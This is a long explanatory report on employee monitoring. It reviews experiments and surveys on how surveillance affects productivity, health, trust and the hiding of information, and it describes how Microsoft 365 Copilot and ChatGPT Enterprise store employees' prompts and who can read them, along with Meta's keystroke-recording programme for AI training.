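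In an eight-month field experiment with airline captains, Gosnell, List and Metcalfe, in *The Impact of Management Practices on Employee Productivity*, tested monitoring, feedback, targets and "pro-social" incentives, which reward good results with a benefit to others. Monitoring and targets were especially effective in making captains more efficient with fuel. They also report improvements in job satisfaction, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of -0.25 for monitoring with targets. Captains have more discretion in how they save fuel on a long flight than someone with a quota of calls has in meeting it, and may take more pride in the work.

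Some evidence from ordinary call centres is also favourable. In *The Invisible Eye?*, employees who were assessed electronically more often scored better on call quality. This is a correlation over time, and supervisors who assess often may also be better in other ways.

### Why these results differ from the averages

The restaurants, the fundraising company and the airline all knew what they wanted to change, and their records measured it fairly directly. Most jobs are harder to measure. Siegel and colleagues cite an experiment by Stanton and Julian in which people concentrated on the monitored parts of the work and neglected the rest. If a call timer makes an agent quicker but less careful, a broad measure of her performance may not change. Researchers told GAO that monitoring tools often miss time spent reading, thinking or helping colleagues.

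This cannot be the whole explanation, because restaurant revenue is a broad measure and it rose. The firms also had theft for monitoring to stop, whereas people in much of the laboratory research did a trivial task with nothing to steal and little reason to slack. Nagin and colleagues similarly found that the effect of monitoring depended heavily on who the workers were and what they thought of the company.

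The fall in restaurant theft could also be consistent with the finding that monitored people break more rules, because the studies measured different things. The restaurant study used sales records, while Siegel and colleagues pooled reports from workers or their colleagues about misconduct, including time wasted online. Even in the same restaurant, waiters could stop cancelling orders and start taking longer breaks. Managers may also introduce monitoring where misconduct is already common, which would produce a positive correlation between the two even if monitoring reduced misconduct.

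For AI assistants, the closest equivalent of the restaurant software is an automatic check for something definite, such as customers' bank details in a prompt. A manager who reads an agent's questions to judge how good she is has nothing as definite as missing cash to look for. The company studies support the automatic check much more strongly than the manager's reading.

### Newer research on health

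In 2025, GAO reviewed more recent studies, published from 2020 to 2024. It found 249 and discarded 67 as irrelevant and 60 as not rigorous enough. It grouped the findings of the remaining 122 by theme but did not pool effect sizes, so its review cannot be used to update the meta-analyses' averages. However, it covers newer technology, such as wearable sensors, and outcomes that the meta-analyses left out.

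Thirty-eight of the studies examined mental health. Eight found harm from constant surveillance, including one that found higher rates of depression among gig workers whose platforms tracked them continuously. Six found that a lack of openness about monitoring was harmful. Two found that workers felt safer when the employer monitored for safety. Such monitoring may reassure people who work alone at remote sites, for example, because someone would notice if they fell.

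The results for physical health look better for employers. Of 36 studies, 13 found that monitoring tools could warn workers of health or safety problems and 13 found that the tools could reduce the risk of injury, while four found a higher risk. People GAO interviewed attributed the higher risk to pressure to work fast. For example, a delivery driver with an unrealistic schedule may take risks in traffic.

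These counts do not show that monitoring prevents more injuries than it causes. Many of the favourable studies tested devices, such as sensors that detect fatigue in construction workers, and one of the 13 on health warnings is a published plan for a study. Even an accurate sensor won't help a tired worker whose supervisor won't let him rest. Some of the studies that found harm are reviews of earlier research, so GAO may have counted the same evidence more than once.

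GAO also examined 26 studies of employment opportunities. Five found that monitoring could disadvantage women, and two found the same for older workers. One reason is that an employer may base its productivity standard on a group with too few older people. An average effect on performance would not reveal these disadvantages, because a system can leave total output unchanged while shifting reprimands from one group of workers to another.

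Many of the newer studies still rely on workers' self-reports, and GAO lists the lack of clinical measurements and long-term research among their weaknesses. The lack of long-term research matters most for stress. Siegel and colleagues argue that even a small effect could do serious damage to someone who is monitored for hours a day over many years. That is plausible, but people also get used to things. By her fifth year, an agent might barely notice the call recorder or might be worn down by it, and nobody can tell from these studies which is more common.

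## What monitoring does to trust and the sharing of information

Monitoring can harm an employer in ways that measures of stress and output may miss. Workers may conclude that the employer distrusts them, or lose their own trust in it, and they may tell managers less of what they know. These effects probably go together, since few people volunteer awkward facts to somebody they distrust. The evidence on trust comes mostly from surveys and imagined workplaces, while the best evidence on information sharing comes from a real factory.

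### The cost of showing distrust

Frey's objection to the economists' account was that workers may take monitoring as a sign of distrust and make less effort. Falk and Kosfeld (2004), in *Distrust*, tested a closely related idea with a laboratory game. One player is the principal, or employer, and the other is the agent, or worker. The agent starts with 120 points and the principal with none. The agent chooses how many points, *x*, to give up, and the principal receives twice that number. The payoffs are

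agent: 120 - *x*

principal: 2*x*

Before the agent chooses how much to give, the principal can either leave the choice free or set a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points in different versions of the game. A selfish agent gives exactly the minimum, or nothing if there isn't one, so a principal who expects the agent to be selfish should always set one.

Most principals left the agent free. The published version, Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, shows when that was wise.

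| Minimum available | Average *x* if the agent is free | Average *x* if the principal imposes the minimum | Principal's average payoff, free and controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 50.2 and 24.4 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 46.0 and 35.0 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 | 34.8 and 50.8 |

Most agents gave less when the principal controlled them by setting a minimum. With a minimum of 5 or 10, principals lost more from willing agents than they gained from selfish ones, but a minimum of 20 was high enough to make up for the loss. When Kosfeld and Falk asked agents how they felt, most of those who had reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

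The game is about control more than monitoring. The principal learns what the agent gave with or without a minimum, which only restricts the agent's choice. A prompt log gives the employer information but leaves the worker free to type what she likes. The nearest office equivalent of the game would be a rule that every call-centre worker must consult the assistant twenty times a day. The principal also decided whether to control one particular agent, which is more of a personal insult than a company-wide policy. The experiment supports Frey's argument, but because of these differences it can't show how much goodwill an employer loses by keeping logs.

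### Feeling less responsible

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) argue in *Stripped of agency* that monitoring can also backfire because monitored people feel less in charge of their own conduct, and so less responsible for it. Someone who normally avoids cheating because she thinks it is wrong may start to see preventing it as the monitor's responsibility.

*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022) describes two studies for a general audience. In a survey of more than 100 American employees, those who were monitored were more likely to report that they had done things like steal equipment and work slowly on purpose. This could be because employers monitor people who misbehave. In the second study, the researchers gave 200 employees tasks on which they could cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more. The experiment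 largely rules out the possibility that misbehavior led to the monitoring.

The effect was weaker among employees who felt that their employer treated them fairly. They were less likely to lose their sense of agency, and so less likely to lose their sense of responsibility. The fundraising experiment by Nagin and colleagues is consistent with this, since the people who exploited weaker checks tended to see the company as uncaring.

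The meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.09 between monitoring and deviance, although Thiel told Brink News that the correlation was strong. In the restaurants that Pierce and colleagues studied, monitoring reduced theft. The small positive correlation and the reduction in theft could both be real. Restaurant Guard searched for a particular kind of theft, so a waiter had good reason to expect that it would catch him. General surveillance may weaken people's own restraint without making them much more likely to be caught at any one thing. If so, an employer that collects data on everything but checks little of it would fare worst. Testing this conjecture would take an experiment comparing narrow and broad monitoring.

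### Whether workers still trust the employer

Workers' trust in their employer differs from their belief that the employer trusts them. Much of the recent research on workers' trust in their employer concerns "people analytics", software that turns records of emails, meetings and other activity into measures for managers. Klöpper (2023), in *Every Break You Take, Every Click You Make*, surveyed employees about imagined workplaces that used such software. They overwhelmingly disliked the idea, which made them worry about privacy and lowered their trust in the organisation so much that they were likely to consider leaving.

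A larger scenario experiment, with 438 German knowledge workers, examined how people react when they learn how much their managers can see. Some products show the worker one screen and the manager another. The worker might get reminders to take breaks, while the manager gets performance figures and an estimate of how likely the worker is to resign. HCL Review's *People Analytics and Trust* describes the experiment. It appears to be the one in *People analytics, trust erosion and intention to leave*, a 2026 article by Klöpper and Frantz Rowe listed on Klöpper's page at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU).

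The software lowered trust and made people more inclined to leave, mainly because they worried about privacy. People who saw everything on the managers' dashboards reacted substantially worse than people who saw only the workers' screen. It made little difference whether the software only counted things or also made predictions and recommendations. These workers seem to have objected to what managers could see rather than to how the software processed it, which weakens the case for rules that single out the most sophisticated systems.

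HCL Review gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how large a difference "substantially worse" describes. The two screens also came from separate studies. Unless the researchers randomly assigned people between the studies, some of the difference could come from who took part in each.

In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) surveyed 435 European crowdworkers, who do online jobs through a platform, in three waves. Workers who perceived more algorithmic surveillance had less trust, thought the arrangement less fair and worried more about privacy. These judgements affected whether they intended to comply with the surveillance, alter it or resist it. Repeated surveys help to show which came first, but a worker who already distrusts a platform may also notice more surveillance on it.

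Their most useful finding concerns what they call decontextualisation, the sense that a system judges work without regard to its circumstances, as with the hotel housekeeper who had no towels. Surveillance damaged trust and fairness more when workers thought the system ignored context, but it raised privacy concerns less, perhaps because such a system seems to know little about the person. This suggests a difficulty for employers. A prompt log could supply the missing context, but somebody would have to read the worker's prompts, which could increase privacy concerns.

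Distrust is a common response to monitoring, but not every study finds that trust collapses, and an employer's conduct can reduce distrust or worsen it. *The fragility of trust in digital workplace surveillance* cites 2025 research by Flatøy and Lund-Tønnesen in which employees' belief that management trusted them held up fairly well under monitoring, even though monitoring affected whether they intended to leave. It also cites work by Miao and colleagues showing that public employees respond differently to monitoring depending on whether they see it as controlling or developmental.

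### What the phone workers hid

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) used a better way to study hidden behaviour than the common one of asking people to admit to it. He studied a factory in southern China with 14,000 workers, owned by the world's second-largest maker of mobile phones. Managers had designed it so that they could see everything, with clear views across floors as long as several football fields, hats coloured by rank, and a whiteboard at each line showing hourly output against the target.

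Bernstein would have stood out on the factory floor, so he placed three Chinese-born students on the lines as ordinary recruits. Only three senior managers knew who the students were. The students lived in the dormitories, worked shifts of up to twelve hours and used their breaks to dictate what they had seen. In eleven working days they collected about 800 hours of observation.

Their fellow workers soon taught them two ways to do the job. One task was to put barcode stickers on small metal covers and scan them. The official method was to stick each label on separately, then take out every circuit board again to scan it. The workers instead scanned the labels still on the roll, then stuck them on a whole tray of covers. One student thought this was at least four times as fast. When a supervisor came near, they went back to the official method. Some workers cut the fingertips off their gloves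 to handle small parts, and put on whole gloves when a customer visited.

Workers on the lines also hid extra people. A student counted 17 workers at 13 stations that were supposed to have one each. When an important visitor came, a colleague led the extra workers to a rest area until the visitor had gone.

Most of these tricks helped production. Bernstein saw output fall when managers were watching, because the workers hid their tricks and used a slower method. The factory paid a flat rate per shift, so these workers, unlike Burawoy's machine operators, were not protecting a bonus. They said that managers didn't understand the work, and that explaining a better method was more trouble than hiding it. A training coordinator who had started on the line said managers would ask how much an idea was worth, and workers had no data to answer with.

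The openness of the factory made hiding easier, because workers could see a coloured hat coming from a long way off and the people who delivered materials passed on warnings. A call-centre agent gets no such warning before her supervisor reads her prompt log. He may read today's questions next month, so she cannot change her behaviour only while he is looking.

### The curtain experiment

Bernstein returned to test what would happen if managers could see less. He had planned to make the work more visible, but changed his mind after the engineers hung a curtain between two lines and a worker said that the crew would be far more productive with curtains all the way round. He chose two production lines at random and had them curtained off for five months. Each line had a day crew and a night crew, so four crews worked behind curtains and 28 worked without them.

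Before the curtains went up, the four crews made an average of 216.0 working data cards an hour, and afterwards they made 240.0. The other crews went from 219.1 to 218.2. The difference-in-differences estimate is

(240.0 - 216.0) - (218.2 - 219.1) = 24.9 an hour

That is a gain of about 12%. Bernstein estimated a smaller gain, between 14.5 and 16.7 cards an hour, in models that adjust for differences between individual lines. His most cautious calculation, which allows for the small number of crews, gives 21.2 cards an hour, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2 to 40. Privacy very probably raised output, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

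People sometimes work harder just because they know researchers are studying them. To guard against this, Bernstein relied on a rumour among the night workers that the curtain was meant for the day shift. The crews that began on nights improved about as much as those that began on days, so the novelty of being in an experiment is unlikely to explain the result.

In interviews, workers gave three reasons for the improvement, with roughly equal weight. They could fix small problems as they arose, try out ideas before having to defend them, and avoid interruptions without putting on an act. The students were surprised by how many people had learned their neighbours' jobs and moved along the line to clear bottlenecks. The random assignment shows that the curtain caused the improvement, but the explanation of why depends on these interviews. Fewer distractions, or the feeling of being a team,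 may account for more of the gain than the workers thought.

The factory's computers still counted every unit, and engineers still followed the figures from their desks, so this is not a case against all monitoring. Workers on the same line could also see one another better than before, since nobody had to hide a shortcut. The curtain removed only the managers' casual view of how people worked. The distinction between output and method also matters for AI assistants. A count of customers helped is like the factory's output figures, while a prompt log records the method, including the false starts, and is much more like standing beside the line.

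### Ideas under an algorithm's eye

The phone workers were hiding from people, and Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, asked whether people react differently to monitoring by software. In two of their experiments, students on video calls invented themes for an amusement park in groups, then invented attractions for it on their own. Some believed a research assistant was monitoring them, and others believed an AI was. The AI was actually an account named "AI Technology Feed". After three minutes, every group received a message that it was not producing enough ideas.

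| | Human monitor | Supposed AI monitor |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (157 people): ideas per person | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| First experiment: criticised the monitoring | 7% | 31% |
| Second experiment (117 people): ideas per person | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| Second experiment: criticised the monitoring | 0% | 12% |

In the first experiment, the human assistant delivered the message aloud, while the AI's message was in writing. The second experiment put both messages in writing and kept both monitors on the call throughout. The gap narrowed but did not disappear.

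These experiments had no group without a monitor, so they cannot show whether human monitoring reduces the number of ideas people offer too. They also cannot show whether the students thought of more attractions but withheld them. Those who believed an AI was monitoring them felt less free, which helped to explain their criticism but not why they offered fewer ideas. Schlund and Zitek suggest that these students may have felt uneasy or had trouble concentrating.

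The experiments also took place before ChatGPT was available, and people may since have become more used to AI or more wary of it. The supposed AI only monitored people and did not help them. A call-centre agent who has just had a good answer from an assistant may feel differently about it.

### Hiding, silence and false data

The common claim that monitoring makes workers "withhold information" can mean at least three things. A worker may hide a practice, such as a forbidden shortcut. She may not report a problem that she knows her manager would want to hear about. Or she may give the system misleading data. Each would need a different remedy, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

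The evidence for hiding is the strongest. In the phone factory, the same workers repeatedly changed their methods when a manager approached and changed back when he left, and they told the students why. It is hard to think of another explanation, even though this was not a randomised comparison. The curtain experiment provides causal evidence that blocking the managers' view raised output, but Bernstein did not count hidden practices.

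Workers may also go from hiding their experiments to giving them up. Harvard Business Review's *The Transparency Trap* (2014), which summarises Bernstein's work, reports that workers who feel exposed sometimes stop experimenting altogether. An employer would find this harder to detect than a hidden shortcut, because there would be no experiment to discover.

The evidence that monitoring stops workers from reporting problems is much weaker. Bernstein mentions that the suggestion boxes on every line stayed empty, which fits the workers' view that explaining things to managers wasn't worth the effort. But suggestion boxes may also stay empty in factories with little monitoring, and he had no such factory for comparison. His experiment measured cards per hour, and Schlund and Zitek counted ideas, so neither measured how many problems workers reported.

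Some evidence points in the other direction. The line leader behind the curtain said that serious problems would still go to the engineers, so privacy did not mean keeping everything quiet. Schlund and Zitek's students became more critical when they thought an AI was monitoring them, but they were criticizing the monitoring itself, in a feedback form that no boss would read. An agent who finds that the company's tariff rules are overcharging customers is in a harder position, particularly if her own calls contain the mistake. It is reasonable to suspect that monitoring would make her less likely to report the problem, but these experiments do not establish that.

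Workers also give monitoring systems misleading data, but how monitoring affects this seems to depend on what the employer checks. At the factory, one student noticed that the whiteboard showed perfect results every hour. The man who filled it in seemed to write 240 without looking at the computer's count. He explained that managers came over to complain whenever the actual figure missed the target, and that the line always made enough by the end of the day. The daily total was sound, but nobody could use the board to find out when the line had slowed down.

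Nagin and colleagues' randomised fundraising experiment supports monitoring, because closer checks reduced false pledges among some of the fundraisers. The company could find out whether a pledge was real by ringing the supposed donor. The factory's managers, by contrast, reacted to missed targets without checking whether the hourly figures were true, which made it safer to record the target than the true figure. An employer that rewards staff for the number of prompts they send would be making the same mistake, because anybody can send more prompts.

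### Whether openness repairs the damage

If workers distrust monitoring because they don't know its purpose, an employer could explain it to them. The draft meta-analysis by Ravid and colleagues seems to support this, since people who knew more about the monitoring were more satisfied. But the German experiment seems to contradict it, because the people who saw most of what managers could see were the most upset.

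Some of the confusion comes from two uses of the word "transparency". Bernstein uses it for managers' view of workers, and found that less of it could be better. The attitude studies use it for workers' knowledge of the monitoring. An employer can have one without the other, for example by explaining in detail to staff that nobody will look at their screens.

Even on the second meaning, the studies conflict less than they seem to. In Ravid and colleagues' four samples, employers with mild monitoring may have been more willing to describe it. What people learn also surely matters more than how much they learn. If the electricity company told its call-centre agents that it deletes prompts after thirty days and that supervisors can't open them, many would be relieved. Few would be relieved to hear that supervisors get a weekly list of each agent's most basic questions, though that announcement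 is just as open. The German participants were told something like the second announcement, and the FAU study mentioned earlier also found that people objected more when managers could see the data.

The purpose of monitoring affected how people responded to it in Schlund and Zitek's largest experiment, which asked 814 people to imagine selling by telephone for a company that analysed a sample of their calls. When an algorithm analysed the calls to evaluate them, participants rated their autonomy at 2.5 on a seven-point scale and their intention to quit at 5.2. When it did so to give them feedback for their own development, the ratings were 3.2 and 4.3. Participants reported less autonomy under algorithms than under human monitors only when the purpose was evaluation. The company collected the same calls in every case, so the results are encouraging for employers that use recordings only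 for training. Schlund and Zitek warn of a backlash if an employer promises to use the data for development and then uses it for evaluation.

Being open about monitoring therefore doesn't solve the problem when workers have good reason to dislike it. HCL Review describes the better reactions of people who saw only the workers' screen as ignorance being bliss, but an employer would be unwise to rely on that ignorance, because someone may see the dashboard over a manager's shoulder. The workers who trusted their employer less after seeing the dashboard were not necessarily mistaken, since they had learned how much the employer knew.

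*Rethinking People Analytics With Inverse Transparency by Design* (Zieglmeier and Pretschner, 2023) proposes a more ambitious kind of openness, in which employees can see every use of their data and who made it. In a three-month trial, students in a simulated software workplace felt empowered by the idea. The students had no pay rise at stake, so real employees might be less pleased to see that a manager had opened their records four times in a week. HCL Review also cites research at software companies suggesting that giving staff and managers equal access to the data could increase trust, but those companies already had collaborative cultures.

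Such a system would do something like what the coloured hats did in the factory: an agent whose prompts are logged would know when her supervisor had looked at them. She would find out only afterwards, so she could not tidy up her questions beforehand, as the phone workers tidied up their gloves. If months went by and nobody had opened the log, she would have a reason to believe the company when it said nobody was reading it.

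## What workplace AI assistants record and who can read it

The assistant doesn't show the agent at the electricity company who can read her prompts. Her employer may keep copies she can't see, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete them. Access to those copies depends on the product, the company's settings and the permissions it has granted. In Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT Enterprise, two assistants sold to employers, anyone else needs special permission to read her words in the company's records, but the software doesn't require her agreement.

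### A prompt in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When a worker asks it a question, the system saves a copy of the exchange in a hidden folder in the worker's mailbox. The copy contains what the worker typed, or the ready-made prompt they clicked, along with the text and links in the reply. Microsoft does not intend users or administrators to open the folder directly, but compliance staff can search it with "eDiscovery" tools, which find electronic evidence for lawsuits and investigations.

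If the company has auditing switched on, the system also writes an audit log entry. According to Microsoft, the entry includes the user, the time, the program she was working in, the AI model and any files or emails Copilot accessed. It records each prompt and reply only as an ID number and a label showing which it is.

Microsoft's descriptions conflict on whether the audit log also holds the text of Copilot conversations. One overview states that the log captures prompts and responses. But *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (2026), a post by davidrobbins on Microsoft's security blog, explains that the log leaves out the text and that an investigator has to search the mailbox to get it. The list of what each log entry contains fits the blog post better.

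Even without the text of the conversation, the file names in an audit entry can be revealing. If a worker asked Copilot about a document called "Grievance procedure" late on a Sunday night, someone reading the entry could guess that the worker was considering a complaint. Companies keep these entries for 180 days by default, according to Microsoft.

To read the question itself, an investigator selects the agent's mailbox and narrows the search by date or keyword. An optional setting adds the rest of the conversation from the 12 hours before and after each match. This is fairer to the agent than showing a single line out of context, but it also gives the investigator more of her questions. Prompts are stored in the same mailbox as emails and Teams chats, and davidrobbins warns that broad searches will therefore return them unless somebody filters them out. A lawyer who wants the agent's emails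 about a disputed bill could come across her questions to Copilot without looking for them.

### How long the copies last

Closing the Copilot chat window only hides the conversation. If a worker deletes it, where Copilot offers that option, the system moves the copy from one hidden folder to another, which compliance staff can still search. If the company keeps prompts for 30 days and a worker deletes a prompt after 10, compliance staff can find it until the 30 days are up, and usually for a few days after that. Microsoft warns that what people see in the app is not an accurate guide to what the company has kept.

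Short deletion rules also take longer than they appear to. Microsoft gives the example of a rule that deletes prompts after one day. Once the day is over, a background job has to find the expired prompt and copy it to the second folder, which typically takes between one and seven days. The prompt stays there for at least another day. The job then has to run again to delete it for good, which takes up to seven more days. At the slow end, that makes

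1 + 7 + 1 + 7 = 16 days

In Microsoft's sample timeline, the prompt is deleted on day 9. A delay of a week or two will not matter to most workers, but a company that tells its staff their prompts are deleted after a day is misinforming them.

A legal hold, which is an order to preserve material that may be needed as evidence, can delay deletion for much longer. If a customer sues over a bill and the company places a hold on the agent's mailbox, nothing there is permanently deleted until the hold ends, whatever the ordinary rule. Prompts unrelated to the lawsuit may therefore be kept as well. When several rules apply to the same prompts, they are kept for the longest period that any of the rules requires.

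When an employer deletes a former worker's account, the system keeps any prompts covered by a retention rule in an inactive mailbox. The rule still applies to them, and compliance staff can still search them, so someone could read the agent's question about the night tariff after she has gone to work for a rival.

Copilot also saves "memories", details about a user that it can use in later conversations. It stores them separately from the prompts, as entries among the user's contacts. Retention rules and legal holds do not cover them, as davidrobbins points out, and deleting a conversation does not delete memories saved from it. If the agent once mentioned that she was recovering from an operation and Copilot saved this, she or an administrator would have to delete that memory separately.

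### ChatGPT Enterprise

ChatGPT Enterprise is OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for large organisations. Employers can access its records through what OpenAI now calls the Compliance Platform, which can send them to a company's own security and legal software. OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) lists conversations with their times, uploaded files and saved memories among the records employers can export.

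Access to conversations is more restricted than access to other records. An ordinary administrator can let a colleague or a program read some logs, such as sign-in records. According to OpenAI, only a workspace owner, who has the highest level of control over the company's account, can grant permission to read conversations. This should keep out curious technicians, but it gives workers little protection from their employer, because the owner acts for the employer.

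The platform keeps its logs for 30 days. A customer can keep them longer by continuously downloading them and storing them under its own policy, so the 30-day limit applies only to OpenAI's copy. The agent could not tell from her screen whether her company deletes her question after a month or keeps it for ten years. Conversations in ChatGPT itself have a separate retention period, which the employer can also set.

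Workers can lock a chat with a PIN, which stops a colleague from opening it on their computer while they are away. The locked chat still appears in the logs, where anyone with permission to read conversations can read it. OpenAI states this clearly in its guidance for administrators, but a worker who locks a chat could easily assume that nobody else can open it.

Every authorised request for compliance data also leaves a record. In principle, an employer could use these records to tell workers when someone had viewed their conversations, much as Zieglmeier and Pretschner proposed. However, OpenAI's stated reasons for keeping them are security and compliance, not informing workers.

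Switching to another assistant may not help the agent either. Microsoft's retention tools can also cover ChatGPT, Google Gemini and DeepSeek if the employer has set up a policy to capture what people type into them. A question she asks Gemini on her work computer could then end up in the same hidden folder as her questions to Copilot. Asking it on her own phone, over her own connection, would be safer, but the company would have no control over any customer data she typed there.

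### What managers and administrators see

Most of the people who look at data about Copilot see usage data rather than prompts.

| Reader | What they can ordinarily see | Can they read the prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Team manager | Figures for a group | No |
| Administrator with usage reports | Prompts sent and active days for each user, with names hidden by default | No |
| Staff with access to the audit log | User, time, program and files for each exchange | No |
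| Compliance or security staff with the right role | Prompts and replies, through searches and alerts | Yes |
| Holder of the conversation permission in ChatGPT Enterprise | Exported conversations | Yes |

One person can hold several of these roles. In a small firm, the same person may run the computers, read the audit log and manage the call centre.

The Copilot Dashboard tracks how much an organisation uses the assistant, and Microsoft (2025) added team views that show managers the figures for their own part of the company. To protect individuals, the software hides results for small groups. The dashboard's default minimum has been ten people with licences, according to Microsoft. For the related insights that managers receive about their teams, Microsoft's *Configure manager settings* allows a minimum as low as five, including the manager.

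A minimum of five makes it harder to work out what one person did, but not impossible. Suppose the figures for a team of six show an average of 25 prompts each one week, or 150 in all. The next week one agent is on holiday, and the other five average 22 each, or 110. The manager might guess that the missing agent sends about 40 prompts a week. She could be wrong, because the others may have had fewer difficult calls, but she could still act on the guess.

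Administrators can see usage figures for individual users. The report on Copilot Chat, the version for people without a full Copilot licence, gives each user's prompt count, active days and last day of use. Microsoft describes these figures as "anonymized by default", which suggests that an administrator can choose to show names. In October 2025, Microsoft began providing prompt counts and active days for each user with a full licence too.

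An employer could rank its staff by sorting a list of how many prompts each worker sent, or by counting entries in the audit log, which records the user for every exchange. Neither method requires anyone to read a prompt. The ranking would be a poor guide to the work, since a worker who sends 60 prompts in a week may be using the assistant well or may have asked the same question six times because the answers were bad.

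Senior leaders and analysts can export more detail. Microsoft's *Data export public preview for Copilot metrics in the Copilot dashboard* describes files with individual rows of usage data and no names. Managers with access only to their own teams cannot download these files. Removing names makes workers harder to identify, but a row could still point to one person if it included, for example, a job title that nobody else held.

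According to Microsoft, someone with a particular viewing role can open a report of Copilot activity, click on an exchange and read it without first starting a legal case. Another tool automatically scans prompts for harassment, threats, adult content and the sharing of sensitive information. It replaces users' names with pseudonyms, at least at first, so a reviewer can consider what someone wrote before learning who wrote it. A company could require a written reason for reading any prompt, but that would be its own rule, because the software checks the reader's role but not their reason.

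### Why employers keep the records

Employers have several good reasons to keep records of AI use, and they call for different records.

Leaks are probably the most pressing concern. Workers can paste customers' details or trade secrets into an assistant, sometimes one run by a company their employer has no contract with. Microsoft's tools can stop a worker from pasting credit card numbers into ChatGPT, or show her a warning that she can override. The restaurant study supports this sort of narrow check. The software has to examine what she pastes, but it doesn't have to keep a year of her questions. If something has already leaked, the audit log can help the company find out which files the assistant used and when.

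Lawsuits are a stronger reason for keeping the text of conversations. If a customer sues because an agent gave him the wrong tariff, the agent's conversation with the assistant may be important evidence, and it might clear her by showing that the software made the mistake. A company that destroyed it after the dispute began could be in serious trouble with the court. This justifies keeping records relevant to a dispute, but it is a much weaker argument for keeping everything workers type in case one arises.

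OpenAI aims its compliance tools at finance, healthcare, legal services and government, where organisations must meet rules on logging and audits. It mentions FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms; HIPAA, the American health privacy law; and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The GDPR gives employers reasons to delete personal data as well as to keep track of it. An electricity company's call centre may have to keep far fewer records than a stockbroker.

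The most ordinary reason for employers to track use of an assistant is cost. Employers pay for many assistants by the user, and Microsoft suggests using the exported figures to follow adoption and adjust the number of licences. If a company has 500 licences and 120 went unused last month, it can save money by reassigning or cancelling them. It can identify the people who aren't using the assistant without reading what the other 380 asked.

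Thomas Randall of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group says in The Daily Upside's *Workplaces Face a Balancing Act with Generative AI Monitoring* that managers may also monitor AI use to see whether people use it too much or too little, to comply with the law, and to improve software. He asks whether workers know about the monitoring and have a say in which data their employer tracks, especially if the data can identify individuals.

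None of these reasons would normally require the agent's own manager to read her questions, but training might. A manager can more easily help her write better prompts if he sees some real ones, although she could choose which ones to show him.

### A patent application for rating prompts

In November 2023, Microsoft applied for a patent on an "insights service" that would observe how each person in a group uses a language model and show the findings to a reviewer. In the filing, as quoted by The Daily Upside, Microsoft justifies the service by warning that people who are bad at prompting are "at risk of falling behind in their careers and education".

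Prosecution Insights' *Insights Service for Large Language Model Prompting* reproduces the patent examiner's detailed response to claims for a service that would group a person's prompts into conversations. The service would label conversations by type of use, such as creative work or research, and as on-task, off-task or inappropriate. It would also rate the prompts as high or low quality. It could use data on how long the person spent on a reply and how often they stopped a reply before it finished or clicked on links.

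Companies apply for patents on many things they never build, so this application does not show that Microsoft has built what it describes. In February 2026 the examiner rejected all 20 claims, although Microsoft can still argue for them or amend them. The examiner objected that the claims covered an abstract idea, because a person could read questions, sort them and report the results without any special machine. The examiner also thought every claim was obvious given earlier work, including an automated system for answering telephone calls and a study of bad questions on Yahoo! Answers.

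The rejection is little comfort to a worker who dislikes the idea, because Microsoft does not need a patent to build such a service. Judging by the examiner's first objection, an employer could also easily do without the service, since anyone with a file of exported conversations can sort them by hand or ask another language model to do it.

It is less clear whether the ratings would be accurate. An experienced agent might type four words because she knows exactly what she needs, while a beginner might write a careful paragraph about the wrong problem. A question about bereavement might look off-task to a reviewer who didn't know that the agent was about to call a customer's widow.

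### When records serve another purpose

Records may be used in ways that the people who made them did not expect. Arianna Anaya, who taught writing at a college, discovered that an administrator was reading her students' papers and her comments on them through the college's learning software. Her students often wrote about abuse, eating disorders and other private matters. Anaya says in Bussewitz (2026), *Your boss’s monitoring app didn’t just watch you*, that a colleague printed out her comments and criticised her casual tone. A few months later, the college did not renew her contract, though she doesn't know exactly why.

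Anaya's comments were made to students rather than to an AI assistant, and her case does not show that they cost her the job. But a prompt log would allow similar complaints about a worker's tone or competence. Some prompts would also give an employer a fair reason for discipline. If a worker used the company's assistant to write threats to a colleague, few people would think the company should ignore them because she had typed them to a machine.

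In a much larger case of reuse, Meta, the owner of Facebook, set out to turn its employees' work into training data. In April 2026 it announced the Model Capability Initiative, software that recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on the work computers of staff in the United States and took occasional screenshots. A keystroke recorder can capture more than a prompt log, including questions typed but deleted before sending.

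Meta wanted AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, to use computers as people do. A spokesperson told LeadDev that this required real examples of people clicking buttons and using menus (*Meta is watching workers' clicks and keystrokes to train AI*, 2026). According to TechTarget, Meta also said it would use the data only to train AI and not to evaluate performance, but staff could not opt out.

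Many employees were angry. Some called the programme "dystopian" in internal messages, according to RTÉ, and worried that it would pick up passwords, health information or their immigration status. Others feared, with some reason, that they were training their replacements. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo in which Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, looked forward to agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them.

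Recording workers' clicks resembles Taylor's practice, as Braverman describes it, of watching machinists to extract what they knew. The comparison is limited because choosing from a drop-down menu takes little skill. Still, a long enough recording would contain the order in which a skilled person does things as well as the clicks.

More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). On 2 June, Meta allowed staff to pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for exemptions. It also reduced the software's drain on laptop batteries after complaints that the software used a lot of power and home internet data. *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (Paul, 2026) quotes a memo in which Meta vice president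 Stephane Kasriel wrote that the team remained confident in the privacy protections it had put in place at launch.

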